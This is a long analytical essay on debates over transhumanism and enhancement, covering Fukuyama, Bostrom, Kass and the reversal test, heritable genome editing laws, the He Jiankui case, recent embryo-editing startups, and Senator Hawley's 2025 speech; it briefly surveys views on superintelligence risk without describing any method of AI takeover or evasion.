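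Francis Fukuyama expected transhumanism to harm equality first. He argued that Americans had slowly extended rights to people whom the founders left out because they came to believe that all humans share an essence that matters more than skin colour or intelligence. His book had called this essence Factor X. People who altered it might claim greater rights, others might feel forced to follow them, and the poorest countries would fall further behind.

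He also argued that human traits are linked, so that people who were never aggressive could not defend themselves and people who never felt jealous would never feel love. Nobody can predict how changing one trait would affect the others, so he asked for the same humility toward human nature that environmentalists ask for toward the rest of nature.

Within weeks Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, divided Fukuyama's argument about equality into three assumptions: that humans share a unique essence, that only beings with this essence deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. He doubted the first but accepted it for the sake of argument. Against the second, he imagined a visitor from space who was conscious and could tell right from wrong. He argued that we would not deny her rights because she lacked a human essence, so we should not deny them to people who had modified their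 own biology. If Fukuyama defined the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, the third assumption would fail, because someone with a better memory or a longer life would still have that capacity.

This is a good answer to the question of who deserves rights, but Fukuyama could reply that he was predicting how people would behave. Equal rights survive only while enough people believe in them, and people may find it easier to believe in them when they resemble each other, even if resemblance shouldn't matter. The history of women's rights supports him, since women had moral agency for all the centuries in which lawmakers ignored it. Bostrom conceded part of this. He expected discrimination for and against enhanced people, and wanted enhancements to be as cheap and widely available as possible. But he did not answer the argument about packages of traits.

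The journalist Ronald Bailey answered Fukuyama in Reason's *Transhumanism*. He imagined engineers finding a gene for suicidal depression and suppressing it. The people born afterwards would be no less human than the many people who never feel suicidal now, and patients who take Prozac often say that it restores their true selves. This shows that nobody needs the full range of human emotions to be human. But Fukuyama mainly argued that a change might unexpectedly damage something we value. Drug trials could catch many such effects, and patients can stop taking a drug. An inherited change is harder to test, because the first subjects take decades to grow up.

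On equality, Bailey argued that political rights had never rested on biology. Slavery and tyranny were common when everyone was unenhanced, and liberal societies now apply the same law to brilliant and stupid people. He expected the first enhancements to be pills that nearly everyone could get. Later, he thought, parents would give their children good genes that luckier children already have, which would reduce inequality. He answered the worry that posthumans might consider ordinary people fit for slavery by noting that stronger societies used to wipe out weaker ones routinely, and that liberal institutions have increasingly restrained them.

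Bailey was right about slavery, but the example also supports Fukuyama's argument. If shared biology did not stop people from enslaving each other, a real biological difference is unlikely to make them kinder. Bailey also relied on liberal institutions staying strong, but Fukuyama feared that enhancement would weaken them.

A later critic challenged Bailey on freedom, which was central to his own case. The New Atlantis' *Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos* shares Kass's worry about coercion, and expects society to treat parents who refuse common enhancements like parents who refuse vaccines, whatever their legal rights. Bailey had cited the Amish as proof that people can opt out of modern life. The essay replies that few people will feel free to refuse if it makes them as marginal as the Amish. It adds that genetic engineering frees a child from chance only by putting other people in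 control. Bailey could answer that schools and vaccines involve similar pressure and control, and that most people are glad of both. That answer seems right for resistance to disease, but much less clearly right for personality. Despite its objections, the essay expects Bailey's side to win in practice, partly because companies could make almost limitless profits.

### Whether posthumans could have dignity

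Bostrom gave a fuller answer in his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He separated the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us from the fear that posthumans would attack everyone else.

Kass had illustrated the first fear with *Brave New World*. Bostrom objected that the people in Huxley's novel are not posthuman, since their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and conditioned them not to want independence. He read the book as a warning against governments that control reproduction, and thought individual choice was the best protection. But Kass believed that free consumers could end up in the same condition without a dictator. Bostrom accepted that some people would choose badly, but he wanted to respond with education and persuasion, as we do now when people waste their lives.

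He then distinguished two meanings of dignity. It can mean moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or it can mean excellence of character. He saw no reason why a posthuman should lack either. He thought posthumans could be given moral status without taking it from infants or disabled people, just as Western societies had recognised women and non-white people as equals without anyone else losing standing.

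First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* summarises Bostrom's case as saying that nobody need fear a posthuman future if we all agree that every form of posthuman has equal dignity. His case depends heavily on that agreement. Ordinary humans might well agree to respect posthumans, but Annas feared that posthumans would not respect ordinary humans. In Bostrom's examples, a stronger group eventually recognised a weaker one, often after a long struggle in which the weaker group could strike, riot or vote. Humans might have no such leverage over posthumans.

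Bostrom answered Annas that he expected a continuous range of people, not two separate species. Kornienko later gave much the same answer. Bostrom added that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but don't. But people have never organised themselves by height the way they have by race and religion.

The argument about excellence continued in the President's Council's 2008 collection on dignity, which included an essay by Bostrom. The New Atlantis's *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's account of dignity but ignored Kolnai's many warnings against the kind of world Bostrom hoped for.

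### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever we already have. Psychologists had found this bias in many settings. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service and about 58% of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had, while fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had.

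Their test for this bias is to ask about the opposite change. Suppose a safe treatment would raise average intelligence from 100 to 110 on today's IQ scale, and a critic says society would be worse off. They would then ask the critic about a treatment that lowers the average to 90, which nearly everyone would also reject. A critic who rejects both changes must believe that 100 is better than either 90 or 110, and needs to explain why the average already happens to be at that favorable point.

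An example with invented numbers shows how convenient it would be for an average of 100 to be better than both 90 and 110. Assume that there is one best average and that society gets worse at the same rate on either side of it. Then 100 is better than both only if the best average is between 95 and 105. If the best average is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150, the chance of that is 10%. If the critic grants that 90 would be worse than 100, the best average must be above 95, which leaves a range of 55 points. An average of 110 would be better than 100 if the best average is above 105, which covers 45 of those points, so the chance that the treatment helps is about 82%.

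The result depends heavily on the size of the change. For a treatment that raised the average to 150, the critic would compare 100 with 50 and 150. If the critic grants that 50 would be worse than 100, the best average must be above 75, and 150 is better than 100 only if the best average is above 125. The chance that this treatment helps is one in three. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes. So it supports modest enhancement much better than it supports a posthuman future, which is what the critics mostly feared. A transhumanist could repeat the test at 110 and again at 120, but the critics had also been warning about a series of small steps, each easy to accept.

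Bostrom and Ord accept four kinds of reason for keeping the status quo, but argue that none of them is a sound objection to raising intelligence.

| Reason to stay put | Where it works or might work | Their reply on intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution has already found the best value | The size of the heart relative to the body | Bigger brains once cost scarce food and made birth more dangerous, and modern life demands more abstract thought |
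| Changing would cost too much | America's switch to metric units | New school curricula are a one-off cost, while the benefit is permanent |
| The change might go badly wrong | A small likely gain with a large possible loss | It might also go unexpectedly well, and cleverer people could prevent other disasters |
| We owe nothing to people who would not otherwise exist | Creating different people whose lives would be better | Present people would benefit too, as they would lose by swallowing lead paint |

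A second version of the test tries to deal with all four at once. A poison in the water will lower the average from 100 to 90, and doctors offset the loss with a gene therapy that permanently adds ten points. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so the average will rise to 110. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to keep it at 100. But using the therapy without any poison would also have produced an average of 110, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would have been good in the first place.

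Critics have several answers to the test. We might refuse to poison a reservoir because poisoning people is wrong, without having a view on whether 110 is better than 100. It also need not be a mistake to value something because it already exists, as when someone refuses to swap an old cathedral for a slightly better new one. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought.

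The reversal test covers only consequences, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, while Kass objected to the means as well. Bostrom and Ord grant that Sandel may pass the test, because he thought parents should have less control over their children's traits than they do. They were harder on the President's Council, which wanted neither longer nor shorter lives and never explained why the current maximum lifespan should be about right.

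### Revulsion as evidence

Transhumanists also denied that Kass's repugnance was good evidence of wrongdoing. Bostrom's best example was test-tube babies. People in the 1970s wrongly predicted that these children would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. He thought fears about designed children had equally little evidence behind them. He argued that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a child might one day feel "programmed".

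In *Caution and the Way Forward*, More tried to explain where this unease comes from. He argued that our ancestors lived so close to disaster that great caution helped them survive. They also could not escape ageing and death, so their cultures taught them to see both as good, or as necessary to a meaningful life. If he is right, people would feel uneasy about much longer lives even if there were nothing wrong with living longer.

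But explaining a feeling does not show that it is mistaken. Fear of snakes also helped our ancestors survive, and some snakes are dangerous. Critics could explain More's optimism the same way, since people who fear death have a strong motive to believe that science will save them. Bostrom and Ord also rely on intuition, because their second test works only if poisoning the reservoir seems absurd to us. They acknowledge that nobody can avoid intuitive judgements, and offer the test as a way to check them. Kass never claimed that revulsion settled the matter, so the two sides were closer than the phrase "yuck factor" suggests, though the record on IVF still counts against him.

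### Proposals for regulating technology

The summit's main practical product was the "proactionary principle", a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology. Max More drafted it to replace the precautionary principle that Annas and colleagues had relied on. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004) welcomed it that May as an answer to opponents of biotechnology.

More's *The Proactionary Principle* puts the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction. They must count the benefits people would lose and judge natural and man-made risks by the same standard. They may restrict an activity only if the harm is severe and reasonably likely, and the restriction must be proportionate. A later version from the Extropy Institute also requires them to set a date to reconsider the restriction. More argued that strict precaution would have deprived us of X-rays and chlorinated water.

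Precaution does leave out the harm that a ban can cause, such as delaying a cure. More's principle has the opposite weakness, because it ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones. A genetic change that might injure somebody's grandchildren therefore gets a low priority, although it gets some extra weight for being hard to reverse. More also wanted people to learn by trying things, which doesn't work if a mistake kills everyone.

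Some transhumanists recognized early that technology could be dangerous. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, called it a double-edged sword. Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, reports that fear of catastrophe had already moved Max More away from libertarianism and toward preventive action by governments. Hughes also favored such action, because no insurance policy could cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere.

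Hughes, a sociologist, thought that if the public had to choose between a free market in enhancements and a ban, it would choose the ban. He therefore wanted regulators to make sure that enhancements were safe, and national health insurance to pay for them. He also expected robots and AI to put many people out of work, and proposed a guaranteed income.

In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, Hughes (2009) hopes to win over critics on the left who mainly care about safety and fair access, though not those who revere human uniqueness. He cites a survey in which progressives outnumbered libertarians two to one among self-described transhumanists, although the Extropians, a prominent group in the movement, were known for their libertarian views.

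His plan answers the worry about a rich elite better than anything Bailey offered. But it depended on universal health insurance, which the United States did not have, and it would have done nothing for the poor countries that Fukuyama mentioned. It would also increase the pressure to conform, because parents could no longer cite cost as a reason to refuse a treatment. And equal access makes some enhancements pointless, since nobody gets ahead by growing taller if everyone does. Bostrom wanted to promote only enhancements that help people even when everyone has them, such as a better immune system.

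### Respectability and publicity

Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Announcement* that the World Transhumanist Association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) adds that the founders hoped to lose the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. The founders started the Journal of Transhumanism and later renamed it the Journal of Evolution and Technology. In 2004 members set up a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, the association also dropped "transhumanist" from its name and became Humanity Plus, or Humanity+.

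In universities, transhumanist arguments gained more acceptance than the transhumanist label did. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The reversal test appeared in Ethics, a leading philosophy journal. In 2007 an anthology of the best papers from two decades of the journal Bioethics included Bostrom's defence of posthuman dignity. Philosophers had begun to treat enhancement as a normal subject, though transhumanism had not become a discipline.

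Fukuyama probably helped transhumanists by putting their movement on Foreign Policy's list of the world's most dangerous ideas. *Transhumanism*, a Bioethics Today blog post, said he had done more to bring the subject into public debate than any of its supporters, and pointed to sympathetic press coverage that followed. This is one blogger's impression, but it is plausible, because Foreign Policy reached many people who had never heard of Max More. Any effect on recruitment is harder to find. The World Transhumanist Association was tiny in 2005, with about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and that figure can't show how many joined because of him.

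Transhumanists deserve little credit for the absence of laws against enhancement. Nobody had introduced a serious bill, and millions of people used stimulants or cosmetic surgery without having read Bostrom. The transhumanists did give academics and journalists a worked-out reply to Kass, so opposition to enhancement no longer looked like the only thoughtful position.

### From enhancement to AI

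Bostrom made one large exception to his defence of enhancement. He imagined somebody creating a being that could take over the planet alone, and thought that superintelligent machines might raise this possibility in a few decades. He wrote that anyone launching such a machine should have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. In his history of the movement he went further and suggested that we could regard proceeding without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features as a crime against humanity. Annas and colleagues had used the same phrase about cloning and heritable modification.

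For AI, Bostrom accepted the burden of proof that transhumanists had refused for biotechnology. A reasonable explanation is that enhanced people would appear gradually, in many varieties, and would live under existing laws. A superintelligence might be a single agent stronger than everyone else combined, and there might be no chance to correct a mistake. Bostrom had already ranked superintelligence high among existential risks, which could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

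Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had once wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, came to a similar view. He argued that simple rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, would have deadly unintended consequences. In 2004 he proposed giving an AI the more indirect goal of working out what people would decide if they knew more and reasoned better, and acting on that.

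At that stage both wanted to make superintelligence safe and were not campaigning to stop it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that people should give up developing AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Several writers replied that a ban was unrealistic and would drive the work underground or to less careful countries. Yudkowsky later changed his mind, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book calling for a halt to superintelligence development.

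Others who had discussed these ideas on the Extropians' email list took the opposite view. The economist Robin Hanson argues that human-level AIs will be our descendants, and that fighting them because they seem strange is an evolutionary mistake. The astronomer Ćirković (2026), who is sympathetic to transhumanism, quotes Hanson with approval in *The penalty of Adams* and calls the fear that AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense". He points out that new forms of life need not destroy older ones. Bacteria flourished after complex cells evolved, and birds did well alongside mammals. These examples show that coexistence is possible but not that it is likely, and humans have driven many large animals to extinction without meaning to.

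His essay, posted on the philosophy of science repository PhilSci Archive, reviews two recent books and concludes that the bioconservative resistance of Kass and Fukuyama is "mostly over". He thinks the new hostility comes from a different worldview. The poet and critic Adam Kirsch treats transhumanists and radical environmentalists as two movements that would both accept a world without us. The science journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley billionaires and thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Becker also attacks research on existential risk, so he gives no credit to the transhumanists who warned about AI.

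Hughes's career fits this account. In the 2000s he argued mostly with Kass and Rifkin, but in 2023 he wrote against the critique of "TESCREAL", an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined to group transhumanism with effective altruism and related beliefs. Two books are weak evidence that the older opposition has disappeared, though, and Ćirković is too angry with both camps to be a neutral judge. Kass and Fukuyama may have fewer followers among writers than before, but many countries still prohibit the heritable genetic changes they opposed.

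## Rules against heritable genome editing

The law restricts heritable genome editing more than almost anything else that critics of transhumanism opposed. Dozens of countries prohibit it, the United States has blocked clinical trials since 2015, and no government openly permits it. The campaigns of the 2000s can't take much credit for the strictest rules, because European governments wrote them before most of the campaigners had started and before Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association.

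### The European rules

In 1982 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, recommended recognising a right to inherit genes that nobody had artificially changed. Scientists had only just learned to alter the genes of mice. Germany made heritable changes to human beings a crime in 1990, and in the same year Britain banned clinics from altering an embryo's genes. In 1994 France added to its civil code a rule that nobody may harm the integrity of the human species.

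The Council of Europe then put the idea into a binding treaty, the Oviedo Convention, which governments began signing in April 1997. Article 13 allows people to alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of changing the genome of any descendants. The first condition rules out all genetic enhancement, even for a consenting adult. The second rules out heritable changes even if they would spare a child a fatal illness. About thirty countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, though they have their own bans on heritable changes.

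Charo points out in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* that human rights treaties usually protect individuals and societies, whereas this one is also meant to protect the species. Its explanatory notes warn that misuse of genetics could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". According to the notes, the ultimate fear is that somebody will produce people, or whole groups of people, with chosen characteristics.

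Article 13 forbids even a safe enhancement that harms no embryo, which hardly any American measure did. It is the best evidence that concern for the species can produce binding law, although memories of eugenics alone would have led to much the same text. The campaigners of the 2000s were not responsible for it, since governments had agreed on the wording by the end of 1996, before the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced. The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed in 2002 would have extended a European rule to the rest of the world.

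A few countries legislated while the campaigns were under way. Australia in 2002 and Canada in 2004 each banned reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes in a single act, and Canada's act lists the integrity of the human genome among the things it protects. Alarm about cloning probably helped, because it made politicians willing to legislate and gave them a bill that could also ban heritable changes. But a Canadian royal commission had already recommended much of this in 1993.

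### How the American rider works

The United States had no statute against heritable genome editing. From the mid-1980s the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy experiments refused to consider any that would make heritable changes, but this policy bound only researchers with links to federal money. In March 2015 a group of scientists suggested a voluntary moratorium. A month later a Chinese team reported that it had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

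That summer the House subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, chaired by Alabama Republican Robert Aderholt, added a rider to its spending bill. President Obama signed the final bill in December.

Under American drug law, anyone who wants to test a new medical product on people must first apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin if the agency does not object within thirty days. The rider therefore could not stop a trial just by denying the FDA money to review the application, because the trial could begin once the thirty days had passed.

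The version for fiscal 2026, in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application for research that creates or modifies a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. It also treats any such application as never received, so the thirty-day review period never starts. A company that went ahead anyway would be running an unauthorised trial. In a 2018 statement quoted in *Genome Editing 2020* (Annas, 2020), the FDA concluded that clinical use "cannot legally proceed in the United States".

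The FDA made that statement about mitochondrial replacement, which swaps a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, for a donor's. Mitochondria carry a little DNA, so the change is heritable. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015 to prevent severe disease, and it has nothing to do with intelligence or beauty. An expert panel that the FDA had commissioned concluded in February 2016 that carefully limited trials would be ethical, but the rider already prevented the FDA from acting on this advice.

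This suggests that Congress wanted more than safety. The FDA could already refuse dangerous trials, so a legislator who trusted the agency and worried only about injured babies would not have needed the rider. Some of its supporters were thinking about embryos. In *Top Areas of Support and Concern in FY26 Appropriations* (2025), the ERLC, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptists, lists the rider among the provisions it favours and describes it as a ban on using embryos in research. Its *FY 2026 Support and Concerns Appropriations Letter* (2025) bases the organisation's requests on the belief that life begins at conception. But the description of the rider is wrong, because it blocks only trials in which edited embryos might be born, and a private laboratory may still edit embryos and destroy them.

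Congress has renewed the rider every year, although House Democrats left it out of their draft in 2019. Aderholt proposed an amendment to restore it, and the Appropriations Committee agreed by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). A voice vote doesn't record who was against, but it suggests that few members wanted to fight over the rider six months after the world learned of the first gene-edited babies.

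The fiscal 2026 act expired on 30 September 2026. The House had already passed its fiscal 2027 agriculture bill on 4 June, with the rider still in it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Congress has not finished the full-year bills, but a stopgap runs until 11 December (Roll Call, 2026, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider remains in force for now. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reports that legislators expect another stopgap lasting until February or March, which would presumably keep the rider in force.

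### Counting the other laws

The fullest count of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), covers 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant policies. Of those 96, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

Policies on editing embryos only in the laboratory varied much more. Eleven countries permitted it, 23 prohibited it, six had unclear policies, and 56 had no policy, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. So where governments agree, they draw the line at pregnancy, as Annas and colleagues had proposed. That is probably why the prohibition spread more easily than a total ban on cloning.

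The figure of 75 probably overstates how many countries would punish a scientist, because the survey counted guidelines, professional codes and treaties as well as statutes. Three of the survey's four researchers, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, told a critic in *Response to Levrier re* (2021) that they had classified the texts and had not tried to predict what courts or legislatures would do with them. Darnovsky and Hasson also worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which had campaigned for these bans since the early 2000s. The center uses the survey in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* to argue that a global agreement may be possible. The data are public and the argument is reasonable, but countries that agree on a prohibition may still disagree about inspections and penalties.

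Some countries' rules have changed since 2020. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In 2024, by contrast, new research ethics guidelines in South Africa set out conditions for heritable editing, although the country's 2003 health act appears to forbid it. Journalists still use the older count. Fortune (2025), for example, reports that 70 countries have a legal or funding ban, which is the survey's 75 minus the five that allow exceptions.

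### He Jiankui

China passed its criminal law in response to the work of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He recruited couples in which the husband had HIV and wanted to make their children resistant to the virus. He made embryos by IVF and used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in 2018, and another woman later gave birth to a third edited child.

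The experiment offered the children very little, since fertility clinics can already stop a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. Charo lists other failings, including inadequate preparatory research and flawed recruitment and consent. In his notes on the case, Annas cites the geneticist Kiran Musunuru's finding that both embryos were mosaic, meaning their cells did not all carry the same genes. Musunuru thinks this should have ruled out using them, because a doctor who tests a few cells of a mosaic embryo can't tell what the rest contain. Annas adds that the consent form did not mention the possibility of twins, and calls a separate agreement about control of the baby's first photograph "just bizarre".

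Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court found that somebody had forged the ethics committee's approval form and sentenced him to three years in prison. He has since been released and told NPR the twins were healthy, but would not answer more detailed questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025).

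Scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously, but they disagreed about what should follow. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit where he presented his work contrasted it with a responsible path to clinical use. In 2019, however, Eric Lander and colleagues called for a five-year global moratorium, and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy asked the US health secretary for a binding one. Neither proposal became a worldwide rule. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), a report from the US National Academies and the UK's Royal Society, described a route to limited clinical use, provided that national and international oversight was in place first.

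The case gives some support to Kass's warning about secret transfers of laboratory embryos. He Jiankui secretly had edited embryos transferred, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not stop him. He then claimed credit in public and went to prison, but officials found out mainly because he wanted to be famous. A clinic that wanted only a wealthy patient's fee would have no reason to make the procedure public.

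Still, the prison sentence and the disgrace seem to have discouraged imitators. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced plans for more edited babies. Annas compares him to the would-be cloners, who mostly wanted publicity, and notes that Russia said it had forbidden the experiment. No other births from edited embryos have been confirmed since. Someone could have succeeded in secret, but a technique this unreliable would probably have produced failures that somebody noticed.

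### Companies since 2025

No business had much reason to challenge these rules until August 2025, when the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. NPR also reported that some observers thought the American rules might change because the Trump administration liked deregulation and supported IVF.

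A second company, Preventive, is better funded, having raised almost $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and set the company up as a public benefit corporation, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately mentioned a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington denies this and says the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows that the technique is safe.

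Preventive also considered testing in the United Arab Emirates, where The Independent reports that embryo editing is legal. The survey by Baylis and colleagues found no country that explicitly permits a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so "legal" may mean only that the rules do not clearly forbid it. Gregory Stock warned in the 2000s that permissive countries would undermine any treaty, and companies now have a practical reason to look for such countries.

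Two of the early companies have already failed. *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying the Financial Times, reports that Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and that Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders quarrelled over where to operate. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough. Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September it was testing its technology on cells in New York. Nucleus Genomics, which sells a $9,999 genetic screening service and has backing from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, is paying for academic research on heritable editing.

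The companies say they want to prevent inherited disease, though some supporters also hope to influence intelligence. Critics who fear that the first goal will lead to the second have a better case than they did in 2002, because there are now investors. But $30 million is a small sum for developing a medical treatment, and a rich person's investment doesn't show that many parents would buy the product.

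In May 2025, a few months before Tie's announcement, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They argued mainly that the technique was unsafe and that few patients needed it. Their members treat existing patients with gene therapies, so another scandal over edited babies could damage their field. The call has no legal force, and by December 2026 the companies had not won any change in American law either.

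The technique is improving. The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Zimmer (2026) describes an experiment on embryos that had inherited one faulty copy of a gene called EYS, which can cause blindness. Researchers cut out the fault and hoped that each embryo would copy the healthy version. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, change DNA without cutting both strands. According to an interview on the Oregon broadcaster OPB (2026), they work like a word processor's search and replace function but still have serious problems. An edit may still reach only some of an embryo's cells, as happened with He's twins.

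### Which reasons did the work

People have given four main reasons for these rules, and each would justify a different law.

| Reason | The law it would justify |
|---|---|
| Safety | A ban that ends when the technique is reliable |
| Consent of future people | A ban on changes that a child might reasonably resent |
| Eugenics | A ban on choosing traits, by editing or by selecting embryos |
| Integrity of the species | A permanent ban on changes that take people beyond the human range |

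The argument about consent probably contributed the least to the bans. Nobody consents to being conceived, and few children would object to having been spared a fatal disease. Charo adds that parents shape a child's life just as permanently through food, schooling and stress. The better version of the argument is that children may feel less free if they learn that somebody chose their traits. That is a reason to restrict designing a child's personality, but existing bans also cover repairing a single faulty gene.

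The species argument does not fit those bans well either. Charo observes that the human genome has always changed and that many people carry Neanderthal DNA. If doctors replace a harmful variant with one that most people already have, the species does not change. Only new capacities could change it, and nobody can yet engineer those. A defender of Article 13 could answer that a ban on all heritable changes is easier to enforce than one that depends on which changes are normal. That is a fair point about enforcement, but the broader ban burdens families with rare diseases.

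Fear of eugenics explains the European rules best, since it accounts for their dates and for the language about groups with chosen characteristics. Charo thinks the fear is exaggerated, because similar predictions failed in the past. Children with Down's syndrome gained acceptance after prenatal testing became available, and Charo wrote in 2018 that parents used embryo testing almost only for serious conditions. The second example is weaker now that companies rank embryos by predicted intelligence. Most countries that ban editing have allowed at least some selection of embryos, so fear of eugenics explains only part of the pattern.

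Safety concerns led scientists to support the restrictions. Without those concerns, researchers might have fought the American rider as they fought the cloning bills. They had little to lose, because the rider did not restrict laboratory work and most couples at risk could already have a healthy child by testing their embryos. No company was selling the technique before 2025. The rule has lasted largely because keeping it required little sacrifice, which would have been true even if Kass and Fukuyama had never written about posthumans.

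The campaigners deserve some credit for defending the ban on heritable editing. The Center for Genetics and Society had argued since 2002 that embryo testing made such editing unnecessary, and that is still one of the best arguments for the ban. If base editing becomes reliable, however, many scientists will lose their main objection, and the people who object on other grounds will have to win without them. The American rule is more vulnerable because it needs a new majority every year, while countries bound by the Oviedo Convention would have to amend the treaty or leave it.

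## Senator Hawley's campaign against transhumanism and AI

In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a regular gathering of the nationalist right, that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Cathy Tie had announced her company for making gene-edited babies a month earlier, but Hawley mentioned genetic engineering in only one sentence. He spoke mostly about artificial intelligence, which he thought Silicon Valley's richest men were pursuing because they hoped to leave their bodies and live forever in the cloud.

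### Huxley and the common man

Hawley named only one transhumanist, the biologist Julian Huxley, who died in 1975. In 1957 Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean that an elite would direct evolution and everyone else would submit to it. He thought Huxley showed the same contempt for working people in saying that society should aim for quality of people rather than quantity, and that ugly towns are immoral.

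Huxley's essay doesn't support Hawley's reading, though Hawley had reason to be suspicious, since Huxley was a eugenicist who later led Britain's Eugenics Society. Huxley wrote that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". His line about quality introduces a plea to slow population growth, and he objected to ugly towns because he thought people needed beauty. Hawley also had little evidence connecting Huxley with anyone now running an AI company. The recent remarks he used were an unattributed claim that AI "will save the world" and a chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Neither remark was about becoming posthuman. The Center for Genetics and Society, by contrast, had quoted living enthusiasts.

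Hawley then argued that transhumanists want to overcome common limits and weaknesses, and so want to replace "the common", "[w]hich means replacing common people". This conflates two kinds of replacement. A treatment that slowed everyone's ageing would replace a common condition without replacing anyone. A self-driving lorry replaces a worker, but its owner may have no interest in transhumanism. Hawley partly conceded this when he said that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If their beliefs don't matter, he has to show that what AI does is harmful, and quoting Huxley doesn't help him do that.

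He also predicted a caste system in which genetically modified people, helped by AI, would rule everyone else. Lee Silver had predicted a similar system in the 1990s, but his did not involve AI. Hawley did not discuss successionism, and the people he attacked want to live forever themselves.

### What he kept from Kass and Fukuyama

Like Kass, Hawley thinks human limits are good for us. In a February 2026 interview with the magazine Compact, he argued that people marry, make friends and spend years raising children because they need each other, and that they need each other because they are limited. He welcomed a cure for cancer but was uneasy about people living five times as long. Kass also had difficulty saying where medicine should stop. Hawley's argument is stronger against the wish to be invulnerable than against long life, since children would still be helpless if their parents lived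 to 300.

Hawley shares Fukuyama's concern for equality but gives it a religious basis. He says that there is only one God, so no class of people may rule the rest. A believer can therefore regard an enhanced person as everyone else's equal without having to define Factor X, which Fukuyama had trouble doing. But then enhancement doesn't remove the grounds for equal rights, and the danger is only that enhanced people would have the power to ignore those rights.

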